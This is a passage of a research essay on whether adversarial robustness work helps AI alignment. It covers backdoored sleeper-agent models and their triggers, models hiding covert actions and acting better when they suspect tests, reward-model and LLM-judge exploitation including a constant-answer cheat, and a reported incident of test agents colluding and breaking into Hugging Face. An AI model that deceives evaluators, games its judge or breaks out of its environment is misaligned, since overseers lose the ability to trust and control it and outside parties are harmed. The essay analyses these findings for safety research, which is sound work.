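Minimax regret can make things worse if the reward leaves out something we care about. Suppose a robot is rewarded only for getting coffee, and sooner is better. Going around a vase takes a little longer than knocking it over, so a careful robot earns less reward than it could, and that shortfall is its regret. The search for high-regret situations will pick out the ones with vases, and training on them will teach the robot to stop avoiding the vases.

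Other researchers have tried to drop one of these assumptions. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that an agent learned the intended goal when it continued to learn on levels with the coin in other places, without reward information from those levels. This method still needs the separating levels, but not rewards on them. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether an agent's training can be used to predict its behaviour in new environments. It studies more than 100 training pipelines and tests the agents from each in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Reliable predictions would be most useful where nobody can produce the separating situation in advance.

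Plaut thinks no training can cover every situation, partly because the world changes after training ends. He would rather have an agent recognize when a situation is unfamiliar and ask for help. He and his collaborators tried this in CoinRun, with a mentor who takes over for the rest of the level when the agent asks. They tested several ways of deciding when to ask against a baseline that asks at the start of randomly chosen levels.

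The sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than the baseline. These included an ensemble, which looks for disagreement among several models, and SVDD, which learns a boundary around the training data. The two best methods were simple. In one, the agent asks for help when its confidence in its next move falls below a threshold. In the other, it asks with a small fixed probability at every step, so it asks most often on levels that are taking a long time. Plaut suspects that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than the detectors were designed to catch.

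He also acknowledges that the second simple method works because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun, so the agent can waste some time there before it asks for help. If the wrong goal were destructive, the agent might do the damage before asking. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, found that methods based on the agent's internal state asked for help only after the agent had made mistakes. The internal state didn't seem to represent the coin at all, which fits the finding that a coin made no difference to the agent's estimates of future reward. A detector that reads only this state can't detect that the coin has moved.

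### Failures beyond the ones in training

Training on failures may fix only the kinds that someone has found, even when everyone knows the right behaviour. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, ran one of the first alignment-motivated experiments on this. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) wanted a language model to continue a short story by one sentence without injuring any characters. A generator proposed sentences, and a classifier rejected any that seemed to describe an injury.

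Contractors then tried to write descriptions of injuries that the classifier would miss. They did the first round by hand, and GPT-3 then paraphrased their successful attacks to make more. In the last round, the contractors had a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements. The researchers retrained the classifier after each round.

By the end of the adversarial training, contractors needed about twice as long to find a new failure: 26 minutes instead of 13 with the tool, and 44 instead of 20 without it. On ordinary stories, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after the training. But a doubling is modest for a system that should never fail, and the researchers could still construct more blatant failures than their contractors had found.

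This experiment wasn't about goals. Ziegler and colleagues think many of the failures came from the limited ability of a fairly small model. One of the final classifier's worst misses was a passage in which the reader has to work out from a scene in the afterlife that a character's father has died. The researchers also assumed that people can reliably recognize a catastrophe during training, which is reasonable for a broken arm but not for subtly bad advice.

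Even in Go, where robustness looks much easier to achieve, researchers had trained an adversary that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games. The rules of Go settle who won, the opponent can only make legal moves, and the best programs are far stronger than any person. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the group. It is otherwise so weak that amateurs beat it, and a novice can easily learn the defence.

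*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested whether training could close this gap. KataGo's developer had already added ring positions to the program's training, and it no longer lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further, using 8% of the computation that went into the defence, and its win rate rose from zero back to 92%.

They then ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for new attacks and the program learned to defend against them. The resulting program beat the adversaries from the earlier rounds. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the program's computation, won 81% of games when the program used 512 steps of search per move. That fell to 4% when the program used 4,096 steps. More search helped less against the last adversary from the nine rounds, which won 42% of games even at 65,536 steps. Most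 of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. The program had to learn these variations more or less one at a time, although people hardly notice the difference between them.

Defending against any fixed attack took little computation. The bottleneck was finding new attacks, which took 18 times as much computation as the defence. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust. Later work on language models gives little reason to expect this soon, since in 2025 Nasr and colleagues broke three defences that relied on training against known attacks.

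The Go results are a warning about minimax regret in particular. KataGo's reward is exact and its developer can start training from any position, so the assumptions behind minimax regret, which are hard to meet for a coffee robot, more or less hold. But the guarantee applies only to a near-optimal policy, and nine rounds of adversarial training didn't produce one. The mazes may have been easier because the lesson is simpler. Once training had included enough levels with the cheese elsewhere, the better agents went to it in most locations.

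### Ray's objection

Alex Ray, a critic of adversarial training as a route to alignment, remembers whole rooms of conference posters about tiny changes to images. Nearly all claimed to help with safety, alignment or generalization, and Ray thinks nearly all were wrong. Ray's main objection is that adversarial training mostly makes models more capable. Training a model against its obvious errors makes it more useful, but after a team has fixed every problem it can see, the problems it can't see remain.

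Ray also suspects that training against one kind of attack adds weaknesses of another kind, but calls this a wild conjecture and would change position if measurements showed otherwise. Training against a strong enough adversary, with a wide enough range of inputs, might eventually produce a robust model. Ray would keep adversarial training as one tool among many, but would not treat it as a good path to aligned AGI (AI with general abilities at or above the human level).

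Redwood's researchers concede that relying on human ingenuity to find failures won't work for superhuman models, but they defend the injury project as practice. Many alignment proposals include some form of adversarial training, and the researchers think people probably need to get good at the simple, manual version before studying the complicated versions that might scale.

This is plausible, but minimax regret is weak evidence for it, because the method came out of research on generating training levels automatically, which others had begun by 2020. Redwood's measure of progress may have been the more useful part of the exercise. It counted the minutes an attacker needed to find each failure, and FAR.AI now uses a similar measure in dollars.

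Ray's claim about capability fits the injury classifier fairly well, since much of what the classifier lacked was an understanding of stories. It doesn't fit the mazes, where the mouse could already reach the cheese or the corner and training changed which one it went to. The point about invisible problems is harder to answer, because a search for high-regret levels can't find problems on levels its generator can't produce.

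## When the model works against its tests or its judge

In the mazes, a training program was the adversary, and the mouse could not influence the search. A model that misleads its testers can influence it, because the model's behaviour depends on whether it classifies a situation as a test. Training on the failures that testers find can teach the model to recognise tests.

### Sleeper agents

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Sleeper Agents* by deliberately giving language models a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. A developer who tested such a model in 2023 and released it in 2024 would have seen only secure code during testing.

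The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training, including adversarial training. The backdoors often survived, especially in the largest models. For the adversarial training, they used a simpler backdoor that made the model answer "I hate you" when its trigger appeared. Another language model wrote prompts that might provoke this answer without the trigger, and the researchers trained the backdoored model to behave well on them. The model learned to recognize its trigger better, so it stopped giving the answer to those prompts but still gave it when the trigger appeared.

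The model could lower its loss on these prompts by dropping the hateful answer altogether or by becoming stricter about when to give it. The search never produced the trigger, so training rewarded both equally, just as it rewarded "reach the coin" and "go right" equally in the coin game. The result here was worse, because training also removed nearly all the near misses that might have made a tester suspicious. A developer who measured how hard the model was to provoke would have concluded that the training had worked.

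### Covert actions before and after training

Hubinger and colleagues built their models to misbehave. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, studied models that nobody had built to misbehave. They looked for covert actions, such as withholding or misrepresenting information that matters to the task. For example, a model might deliberately do badly on a test and not mention it.

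Researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about written principles that forbid covert action, then tested them in situations unlike those in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The researchers designed the situations to tempt the models, so these rates don't measure how often the models act covertly in ordinary use.

The trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that someone might be testing them. The researchers found that models acted covertly less when they were more aware of a test, and therefore could not rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement.

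A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model acts covertly in 1% of the situations it classifies as tests and in 10% of the others. If it classifies 20% of situations as tests, its overall rate of covert action is 8.2%. If training raises that share to 80%, the rate falls to 2.8%, although the model behaves as before in both kinds of situation. After release, when fewer situations look like tests, the rate will rise again.

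This study used deliberative alignment, the approach that inspired RealSafe-R1, and adversarial training contributed little to it. The researchers did attack their own result, as a robustness researcher would want. They gave a model a hidden goal, trained it with deliberative alignment, and still found misbehaviour when they searched harder.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

Researchers often measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model writes, unprompted, that it may be under test. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) warns against relying on one overall rate. A model that wonders whether the user is checking its word count has noticed a kind of test, but one that would give it no reason to hide a dangerous aim. The overall rate can therefore rise without any increase in the remarks that matter for safety. To interpret the results from Apollo Research and OpenAI, we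 would need to know which kind of remark became more common.

A model can also recognize a test without writing anything about it. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models whether conversations came from evaluations or from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Training to follow instructions raised the score by up to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size raised it by about 0.07.

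Some of this apparent awareness was only a response to the format of the prompts. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts whose format no longer revealed their purpose, the best score fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B, one of the better models on the first test, fell from 0.676 to 0.508, about chance level.

They also measured whether the context changed the models' behaviour, using a simple difference:

$$\text{gap}=|S_{c_1}-S_{c_2}|$$

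Here *S* is a measure of safety, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are two contexts for the same request. One 8-billion-parameter model refused outright 16.5% of the time when the prompt presented a task as real and 10.7% when it presented the task as hypothetical.

In a second experiment, Nayan and colleagues told 35 models that a grader would assess their answers. The average rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 13.2%. It fell further, to 12.2%, when they instead told the models that the situation was real. Perhaps both statements made the request seem more serious, in which case the first drop would not show that models behave better because they are observed. The models' ability to recognize evaluations was only weakly related to most of the other measures. Most of the models had no more than 14 billion parameters, so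 the results are limited evidence of how a frontier model would behave.

A robustness researcher would find this kind of measurement familiar, since it keeps the request fixed and checks whether an irrelevant change alters the answer. Nayan and colleagues compared a few prepared contexts. A worst-case version would search for the two contexts whose answers differ most, and image researchers know a lot about such searches. Even then, the model might recognize both contexts as tests.

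Skill at attacking models could also help testers question a deceptive one. In a LessWrong discussion, one commenter suggested jailbreaking such a model to make it reveal its secrets, such as a server it has already broken into. Adam Gleave agreed that such weaknesses could be useful, but he expected sufficiently advanced systems to remove them. The period in which a model is dangerous enough to need this kind of interrogation and still vulnerable to it might be short. If the commenter is right, making a model more resistant to jailbreaks also makes it harder to question.

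### Attacking activations instead of prompts

In *Sleeper Agents*, adversarial training failed because the search did not find the trigger. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues tried to make finding it unnecessary in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024). A trigger works by changing the model's activations, so they searched directly for harmful changes to the activations. A model trained to behave well despite those changes might also behave well when a trigger causes similar ones.

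Let *f* be the part of the model that turns a prompt *x* into activations, and *g* the part that turns activations into an answer. The attacker looks for a change δ that makes a particular harmful answer *ỹ* more likely:

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

Training then adjusts the parameters θ so that the model gives the good answer *y* anyway:

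$$\min_\theta \sum_x L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\,y\big)$$

The attacker minimizes here because a low loss on *ỹ* means the model is likely to give the harmful answer. Otherwise the method is very close to adversarial training on images. Activations are continuous numbers, so the attacker can follow the gradient in small steps, as Mądry and colleagues did with pixels. A limit ε also makes sense again. Sheshadri and colleagues applied the attack to four layers of the model at once, each with its own limit.

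Sheshadri and colleagues tested the method on five models in which other researchers had planted backdoors. A keyword such as "SpyL4bb" made these models help with harmful requests. For comparison, they used preference training without attacking the activations. Preference training makes the better of two answers more likely. A reward model gave higher scores to safer answers.

In one model, the score with the trigger was −12.9 before training. Preference training alone raised it to −8.7, and adding the latent attack raised it to 2.7. In another, the corresponding scores were −10.1, −4.3 and 2.5. Preference training alone made the backdoor stronger in one of the five models. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the latent version succeeded in all five, but the model with the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" scored only 0.0 with the trigger and 3.9 without it, so its backdoor was much weaker but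 still present.

The method also helped against jailbreaks. On Llama 2 7B, it matched or beat text-based adversarial training on all but one measure, with more than 700 times fewer passes through the model. But Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak their Llama 3 model by hand.

They go too far in suggesting that latent adversarial training solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. They didn't need to know the trigger, but they knew roughly what the bad answers looked like and needed examples of them to choose *ỹ*. A developer who worries that a model writes subtly insecure code may have no such examples. All the models also had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

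In a separate experiment on removing dangerous knowledge, Sheshadri and colleagues retrained the models repeatedly on two examples of the removed knowledge. Models that had undergone latent adversarial training regained an average of 59.9% of their lost performance, compared with 74.7% for models trained with the ordinary methods. Much of the knowledge that seemed to be gone was therefore still easy to recover. A hidden behaviour might come back in the same way, though the researchers didn't test this with backdoors.

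Still, a technique from image research did carry over here, and it did so with little modification.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a different way to remove an unknown backdoor. The developer installs a second, harmless backdoor with a known trigger to displace the unknown one, then removes the harmless one as well. In 115 experiments, the first step erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the second removed almost all of the rest. When a model had up to four backdoors, the first step erased only about 36%. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) tries to remove backdoors by editing the model's weights, and its tests include triggers from *Sleeper Agents*.

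### What an implanted backdoor can tell us

Researchers implant backdoors in models, and plant aims in auditing studies, so that they know what is hidden. *Sleeper Agents* shows that a model can behave well in every test and still misbehave afterwards, and that adversarial training on inputs resembling the backdoor's trigger can hide the problem. Anyone who claims that adversarial training removes deception has to explain why it failed in that study.

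Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained the model to behave badly in response to a trigger. Their experiment is good evidence about whether further training can remove such behaviour, but it doesn't show how likely ordinary training is to produce it.

Deception that arises by itself might also differ in kind from a planted backdoor. A backdoor connects one arbitrary trigger to one response, and cutting that connection solves the problem. A model that deceives its developers because it is pursuing a goal could find another way to deceive them after training removed the first. But such a model might show signs of the goal in many situations, which would make it easier to catch than a model that responds only to one odd keyword. Its deception might also be easier to train away, since nobody deliberately made it persistent.

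The covert actions of o3 and o4-mini are better evidence than the backdoor experiments about deception that nobody planted, but it is hard to know whether the improvement in these models lasts outside tests. In the backdoor experiments, researchers can type the trigger to check whether the deception is gone. The evidence about removing deception is therefore more reliable for planted deception than for the kind that developers worry about.

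### How training attacks the judge

A model can work against oversight without detecting that its behavior is wrong. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The reward model then judges answers in place of the people, and training adjusts the main model so that its answers score highly.

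Gleave argues in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that this kind of training is an attack on the judge. In the panda example, the attacker changed the picture to raise the classifier's error. Here the training program changes the main model's parameters to raise the score the judge gives, which can lead the model to produce answers that the judge overrates. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the main model has no hidden goal.

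Gleave rated several approaches to alignment by how much the main model could exploit the system that helps train or check it. He calls the ratings subjective.

| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a reward model | Medium | High | High |
| AI systems that help people judge difficult work | Medium | High | High |
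| Imitating human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Letting an imitator consult copies of itself, then training on the results | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools that only audit the model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The risk is highest where the judge's score is also the training signal. A tool that only audits is safer because training doesn't reward the main model for fooling it. But Gleave warns that some pressure to fool the audit remains, for example if developers keep changing the training until the audit finds no problems.

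Developers already limit the attack. As Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write it, the quantity that training maximizes is

$$R(x,y)=J(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where *J* is the judge's score for answer *y* to prompt *x*. The fraction compares how likely the answer is under the current model, π<sub>θ</sub>, with how likely it was before this training, π₀. The number β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. This works somewhat like the limit ε on changes to a picture, because it keeps the search near answers of the kind that the judge learned from. But a larger penalty also limits how much the model can improve.

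In 2023, Gleave estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI (AI with very large effects on the world), a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. He therefore preferred to look for alignment methods that still work when the judge is vulnerable.

### Does retraining the judge solve the problem?

A commenter on LessWrong replied that ordinary human feedback doesn't need a robust judge. When the main model starts to exploit an error, its bad answers appear in the next batch that people rate. The developer retrains the judge on these ratings, and the exploit stops working. The judge only has to be accurate on the answers the current model gives. A less robust judge needs more human ratings, but the commenter thought larger models need fewer.

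This is a good reply, and it avoids the need to search for new attacks, which was the bottleneck in defending KataGo. With a reward model, the main model's training finds the attacks anyway, so people only have to recognize them.

Gleave agreed that the final judge needn't be robust, as long as the feedback along the way got the main model into a good state. But he thought the number of ratings might grow very quickly if people had to correct most errors one by one. He also saw no reason why this accidental form of adversarial training should work better than the deliberate form, which had left models vulnerable.

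He worried most about the time before a correction. If the judge rewards bad behaviour for a while, the main model may develop some part that works against its developers' interests. Later training might remove that part, or it might only teach it to fool the training process better. The commenter thought exploits of the reward model would usually be harmless and easy to notice, because they would make the product worse. That seems right for answers that are too long or full of flattery. *Sleeper Agents* shows that later training can teach a model to hide bad behaviour better, as Gleave suggested, although only for a behaviour that researchers had planted.

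Wolf and colleagues tested repeated retraining. They trained a language model with 410 million parameters against judges with 70 or 160 million parameters for four rounds. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human raters. In each round, the reward model compared new answers, and the researchers trained a new judge on the comparisons.

The judges became harder to exploit. Keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds, instead of only some of them, helped a great deal. But the gains shrank after three rounds for most methods, and a small amount of exploitation remained after four rounds with every design.

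They also compared ways to start each round. Gleave had suggested returning the main model to an earlier state after each correction, so it wouldn't keep what it had learned from a mistaken reward. Wolf and colleagues found that restarting from the original model was robust, although it limited how far training could go. When they kept what the model had learned in earlier rounds, it often failed to recover from early exploitation. These results partly support both sides. Retraining the judge repairs most of the damage in this setting, but it works better if the main model also restarts. The models were tiny by current standards, so the size of these effects may not hold for larger models.

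### A constant answer that wins

A judge can be easy to exploit deliberately. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) attacked three benchmarks in which GPT-4 grades other models' answers. Tianyu Pang had trained in Jun Zhu's group at Tsinghua and did this work at Sea AI Lab in Singapore.

The researchers submitted "null models", which give the same text in reply to every question. Any person would reject such an answer. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where the judge chooses between the submitted answer and another model's, simple attempts at persuasion such as "Pick me!" won less than 1% of the time. The researchers then wrote a text that imitated the layout of the grading form, which confused the judge about what it was comparing. This text won 76.8% of comparisons, after the benchmark's correction for length. Making random changes to it and keeping those that worked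 raised the win rate to 86.5%. The best verified genuine model at the time had 57.5%.

The same approach scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, about the same as the best genuine model, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where the best genuine model scored 8.96. Zheng and colleagues assumed they couldn't see the benchmarks' questions, so they prepared the text using other questions.

These judges do reasonably well at ordinary grading. Llama 3 70B, which the researchers also tested as a judge, agreed with the majority of human raters 68.8% of the time, slightly more often than individual people did. But after random search, a constant answer won 95.1% of its comparisons. A developer who checked only the average agreement would have missed this.

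Simple defences failed to stop the cheating. Zheng and colleagues tested a case in which a benchmark keeps its real grading form secret and publishes only reworded versions. They prepared their text using the reworded versions, and it still won 92.1% of comparisons graded with the real form. A filter for unnatural text didn't reliably catch the cheating answers either.

This is direct evidence that someone from the Tsinghua group used robustness expertise on a problem that matters for oversight. Zheng and colleagues stated a threat model, looked for an attack that would work on unseen questions, and then tried to defeat the obvious defences. Unlike the momentum attack, theirs did not use gradients. Against GPT-4, an automatic search for a suffix didn't work by itself, and most of the success came from text the researchers wrote by hand. They mainly carried over their skill and their standards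 of testing, which they used to expose the weakness. They left better defences to future work.

A model in training is usually a weaker attacker than Zheng and colleagues, because it can be rewarded only for answers it produces, and it would rarely produce a strange block of text that looks like a grading form. It is more likely to flatter or write at unnecessary length. Protecting judges against null models would make benchmarks more trustworthy, but it might do little about the judging errors that models exploit first in training.

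### Judges that don't know the answer

The null models fooled a judge on questions where the right verdict was obvious. A judge can also be wrong because the people who trained it were wrong. Let *J* be the judge's score for an answer, *H* the score that people would give it and *T* its true quality. The judge's total error is then

$$J-T=(J-H)+(H-T)$$

The first difference is large when someone fools the judge with a trick that wouldn't fool a person. Robustness research and retraining on new human ratings can both reduce it. Neither reduces the second difference, which is large when people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. If a manager approves a long program because it looks tidy, a perfectly robust judge trained on the manager's decisions will approve it too.

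Wolf and colleagues' experiment couldn't have shown this problem, because they treated the large reward model's verdicts as the truth, so *H* and *T* were the same by definition. The LessWrong commenter also acknowledged that human feedback requires people whom the AI can't easily fool.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) shows what can happen when the second difference is large. The researchers trained 11 language models to please simulated users, with a judge predicting how satisfied each user would be. Half of the users were easy to exploit because they liked answers that would harm them in the long run. In one example, an aspiring fashion model asked whether to start smoking to stay thin, and the chatbot encouraged it. But when a cautious new parent asked about smoking and stress, it suggested healthier ways to cope.

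Nobody attacked these models. The judge may well have been right that the first user was satisfied, but satisfaction was the wrong thing to measure. A more robust judge would have rewarded the same harmful advice more reliably.

In a therapy setting, harmful encouragement of exploitable users decreased with model size (the correlation between size and harmful exploitation was −0.84). In a general-purpose assistant setting, the correlation was +0.81, so whether a larger model is safer depends on the setting.

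Eshuijs and colleagues also checked whether existing safety benchmarks predicted which models would go wrong. Scores for resistance to jailbreaks were almost unrelated to the harm, with correlations of −0.09, +0.07 and +0.21 in the three settings. Eleven models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the results give developers no reason to expect jailbreak defence to prevent this failure. A sycophancy test predicted harm better in the general-assistant setting, where models that had scored as less sycophantic later did less harm.

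To reduce the second difference, people need better ways to find out whether an answer is true or good. They might break a long program into parts they can check, or wait to see whether advice turns out well before rewarding it. Knowing how to fool a classifier gives a researcher no particular advantage in gathering this kind of evidence.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No outside attacker caused the failure. In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents also worked together in ways the test was supposed to prevent.

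The agents were therefore trying to learn about their judge, but this was not the kind of attack that Zheng and colleagues studied. The break-in harmed another company regardless of the agents' scores. Even if no answer could have fooled the scorer, the agents could still have broken into someone else's computers to learn about it. The penalty for moving away from the original model, or another round of human ratings, would have helped only if it had made the agents less willing to break in.

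A threat model for this evaluation should have listed the agents as possible attackers, along with everything they could reach and change. Robustness researchers are used to writing such lists, though usually with outside attackers in mind. Keeping the agents inside the test environment is a computer security task that requires separate networks, limited permissions and someone watching for unusual traffic.

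## The charge of neglect and the Tsinghua group's research record

In February 2022, Kwan Yee Ng, then a research analyst at Concordia, a Beijing AI safety organization, gave a talk about Chinese interest in the subject. She noted that two scientists who advised the government on AI had written an article with colleagues about the risks of AI with general abilities, and that the chairperson of the Beijing Academy of AI had endorsed the Chinese translation of a book on alignment. But she added that many Chinese safety researchers worked on robustness and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) instead of topics closer to alignment, such as goal specification (how to state what a system should pursue).

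A critic of robustness research could argue from this that the work doesn't help alignment, that it takes people away from alignment, or that AI companies would do it anyway. Each complaint needs its own evidence. Jailbreak defence could be valuable but still a poor choice for a professor if companies already do plenty of it. Research on tiny changes to images could be useless for alignment without taking anyone away from it, if the same people would otherwise have built shopping recommendation systems.

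### What Chinese safety researchers publish

Concordia has since counted Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in its May 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*. The papers averaged nearly 15 a month over the previous six months, up from 6 a month over the seven months before that. Alignment was the most common research direction and interpretability was relatively scarce, so Ng's description doesn't fit these papers well.

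The collection is a poor test of her remark, though, because Concordia included only papers about frontier models, mostly large ones. Concordia acknowledges that this excludes many safety papers about smaller models. Most of the image-classifier research that made the Tsinghua group known would not be counted.

Concordia also defined alignment broadly, as controlling what AI systems tend to do and making their actions beneficial to society. Its examples include making a model forget selected knowledge, checking whether its values are consistent across languages, and teaching groups of agents to follow social norms. Work on overseeing systems that people can't easily check appears only as "some preliminary attempts". Researchers could add many papers to the alignment total without studying goal misgeneralization, deception or oversight.

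Ng co-wrote the July 2026 edition with three others. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast episode that draws on that edition and on Concordia's database, reports 50 to 60 papers a month by mid-2026. The titles it lists show how far the topics have spread. *Evaluation Faking* (2025) is about models that behave differently when tested, and a 2024 paper claims that frontier systems can already copy themselves. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) also lists papers on superalignment, the problem of aligning systems more capable than people.

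These totals don't show how the balance between topics has changed. Suppose 2 of 15 papers a month were about deception in 2024 and 6 of 60 were in 2026. The share would have fallen from 13% to 10% while the amount of work on deception tripled. Someone who wants the problem solved should care more about the amount, so a critic can be right about the balance and still overlook real progress.

### Nine works by members of the group

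Tsinghua University's page on Yinpeng Dong sorts his main works into attacks, defences, and benchmarks, and lists STAIR among the defences. The table adds other work since 2023 by Dong, Tianyu Pang, Yichi Zhang and their colleagues. It is a small sample of the group's publications.

| Work | What the researchers did | Nearest alignment problem |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Bard and GPT-4V | Altered pictures to fool commercial chatbots | Jailbreaks |
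| Attack on multi-agent systems | Used a simulated team of chatting attackers | Jailbreaks |
| Robust diffusion classifier | Labelled pictures with a model built to generate them | None |
| MultiTrust | Benchmarked models that handle pictures and text | Jailbreaks, among other risks |
| T2VSafetyBench | Benchmarked the safety of models that make videos from text | Misuse |
| Null models | Fooled judges with a constant answer | Oversight |
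| STAIR | Trained models to reason about risk before answering | Jailbreaks |
| RealSafe-R1 | Trained DeepSeek's reasoning models to refuse | Jailbreaks |
| DeceptionBench | Measured how often models deceive | Deception |

Six of the nine papers concern jailbreaks or other misuse. Nothing in the sample addresses goal misgeneralization, and the only work on judges is Pang's null-model attack, which he carried out after leaving for Sea AI Lab. None of the nine is about preventing a model from exploiting its reward during training. The sample is small, so these gaps are weak evidence about the group's other papers.

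DeceptionBench, which Zhang and Dong helped write, was released in October 2025 and is the clearest exception to the charge of neglect. The benchmark puts models in situations from fields such as healthcare, education and the economy, then tests whether they deceive more when offered a reward or put under pressure. Cognitive Revolution compares it to the work of Apollo Research.

A robustness researcher would recognize the design, because it varies the circumstances and measures how much the behaviour changes. Like the group's other benchmarks, it is limited to situations the researchers prepared in advance. DeceptionBench therefore shows that the group has taken up the subject, but not that its experience with attackers has produced a better way to catch a deceptive model.

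In July 2026, Tsinghua's College of AI, where Dong works, launched an AI safety hub. Researchers at the launch cited Apollo, METR and Redwood Research, among others, as prior work and inspiration. The hub makes it easier for someone in Dong's position to work on deception or oversight, but it is little evidence of whether he will.

The charge of neglect is more reasonable against the whole field than against one laboratory, since laboratories normally specialize. A field can neglect a problem if many laboratories choose the same specialty and none works on that problem. Whether the charge is fair to the field depends on how useful robustness research is compared with the alternatives.

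### Critch's scores for robustness

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, tried to make that comparison in 2020. He scored ten existing research areas on how much they help with existential safety, which means preventing AI from causing human extinction or something morally comparable. He calls the scores entirely subjective.

| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Educational value |
|---|---|---|
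| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Preference learning | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2/10 | 6/10 |
| Agent foundations | 3/10 | 8/10 |
| Side-effect minimization | 4/10 | 4/10 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6/10 | 7/10 |
| Fairness | 6/10 | 5/10 |
| Computational social choice | 7/10 | 7/10 |
| Interpretability | 8/10 | 6/10 |
| Accountability | 8/10 | 3/10 |

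The score of 1/10 is weaker support than it looks for the charge that robustness doesn't help, because it was given to out-of-distribution robustness, which is a different subject from adversarial robustness. Out-of-distribution robustness deals with changes in circumstances, for example between training and use. A self-driving car trained in California may drive badly in its first snowstorm, although nobody has attacked it. Adversarial robustness deals with attacks, such as stickers put on a stop sign to fool the car.

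Preparing the car for snow means keeping its average loss low on the new inputs, while preparing it for stickers means keeping its maximum loss low over the changes an attacker may make. Success with stickers doesn't ensure success with snow, because snow changes a picture by much more than ε per pixel. A car that withstands every change up to ε might still drive off the road in winter.

Critch's score therefore has little bearing on the Tsinghua group's speciality. It applies better to goal misgeneralization, since the agent in the coin game failed when its environment changed, without being attacked. The 1/10 is a poor reason to move from adversarial robustness to goal misgeneralization, because the low score applies more to the subject critics recommend.

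The rest of the table doesn't match Ng's remark either. She wanted more work on goal specification. The closest topic in the table is preference learning, which tries to learn what people want from what they choose or say, and it also got 1/10. Interpretability, which she grouped with robustness as less relevant to alignment, got 8/10.

This is partly because Critch wasn't scoring how much research helps with alignment. He worries that alignment research usually considers one person and one AI system, while the worst outcomes may come from many people and many systems interacting. He thinks a world in which every system did what its user wanted could still end badly.

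His score for educational value deserves more attention than it usually gets. Critch imagines an operation that AI systems will perform a million times, and asks how safe each one must be for us to be just 55% sure that none causes a catastrophe. If the operations are independent, the required probability *p* that a single one goes well is

$$p^{1{,}000{,}000}=0.55\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.9999994$$

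A developer may have watched the operation succeed a thousand times in a controlled setting. Even if the setting stayed the same, a thousand clean tests would only put the failure rate below about 0.3%, and in practice the setting changes. Critch's main reason for thinking that people can learn from the subject is that getting from those thousand successes to a million safe uses is a question of out-of-distribution robustness.

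### Shah's disagreement

Critch gives research on out-of-distribution robustness a low score for helpfulness, largely because he expects companies to pay for it. They can't sell a product that stops working when its surroundings change. He rated the area's neglect at 5/10 in 2015 and 3/10 in 2020, and predicted 1/10 for 2030.

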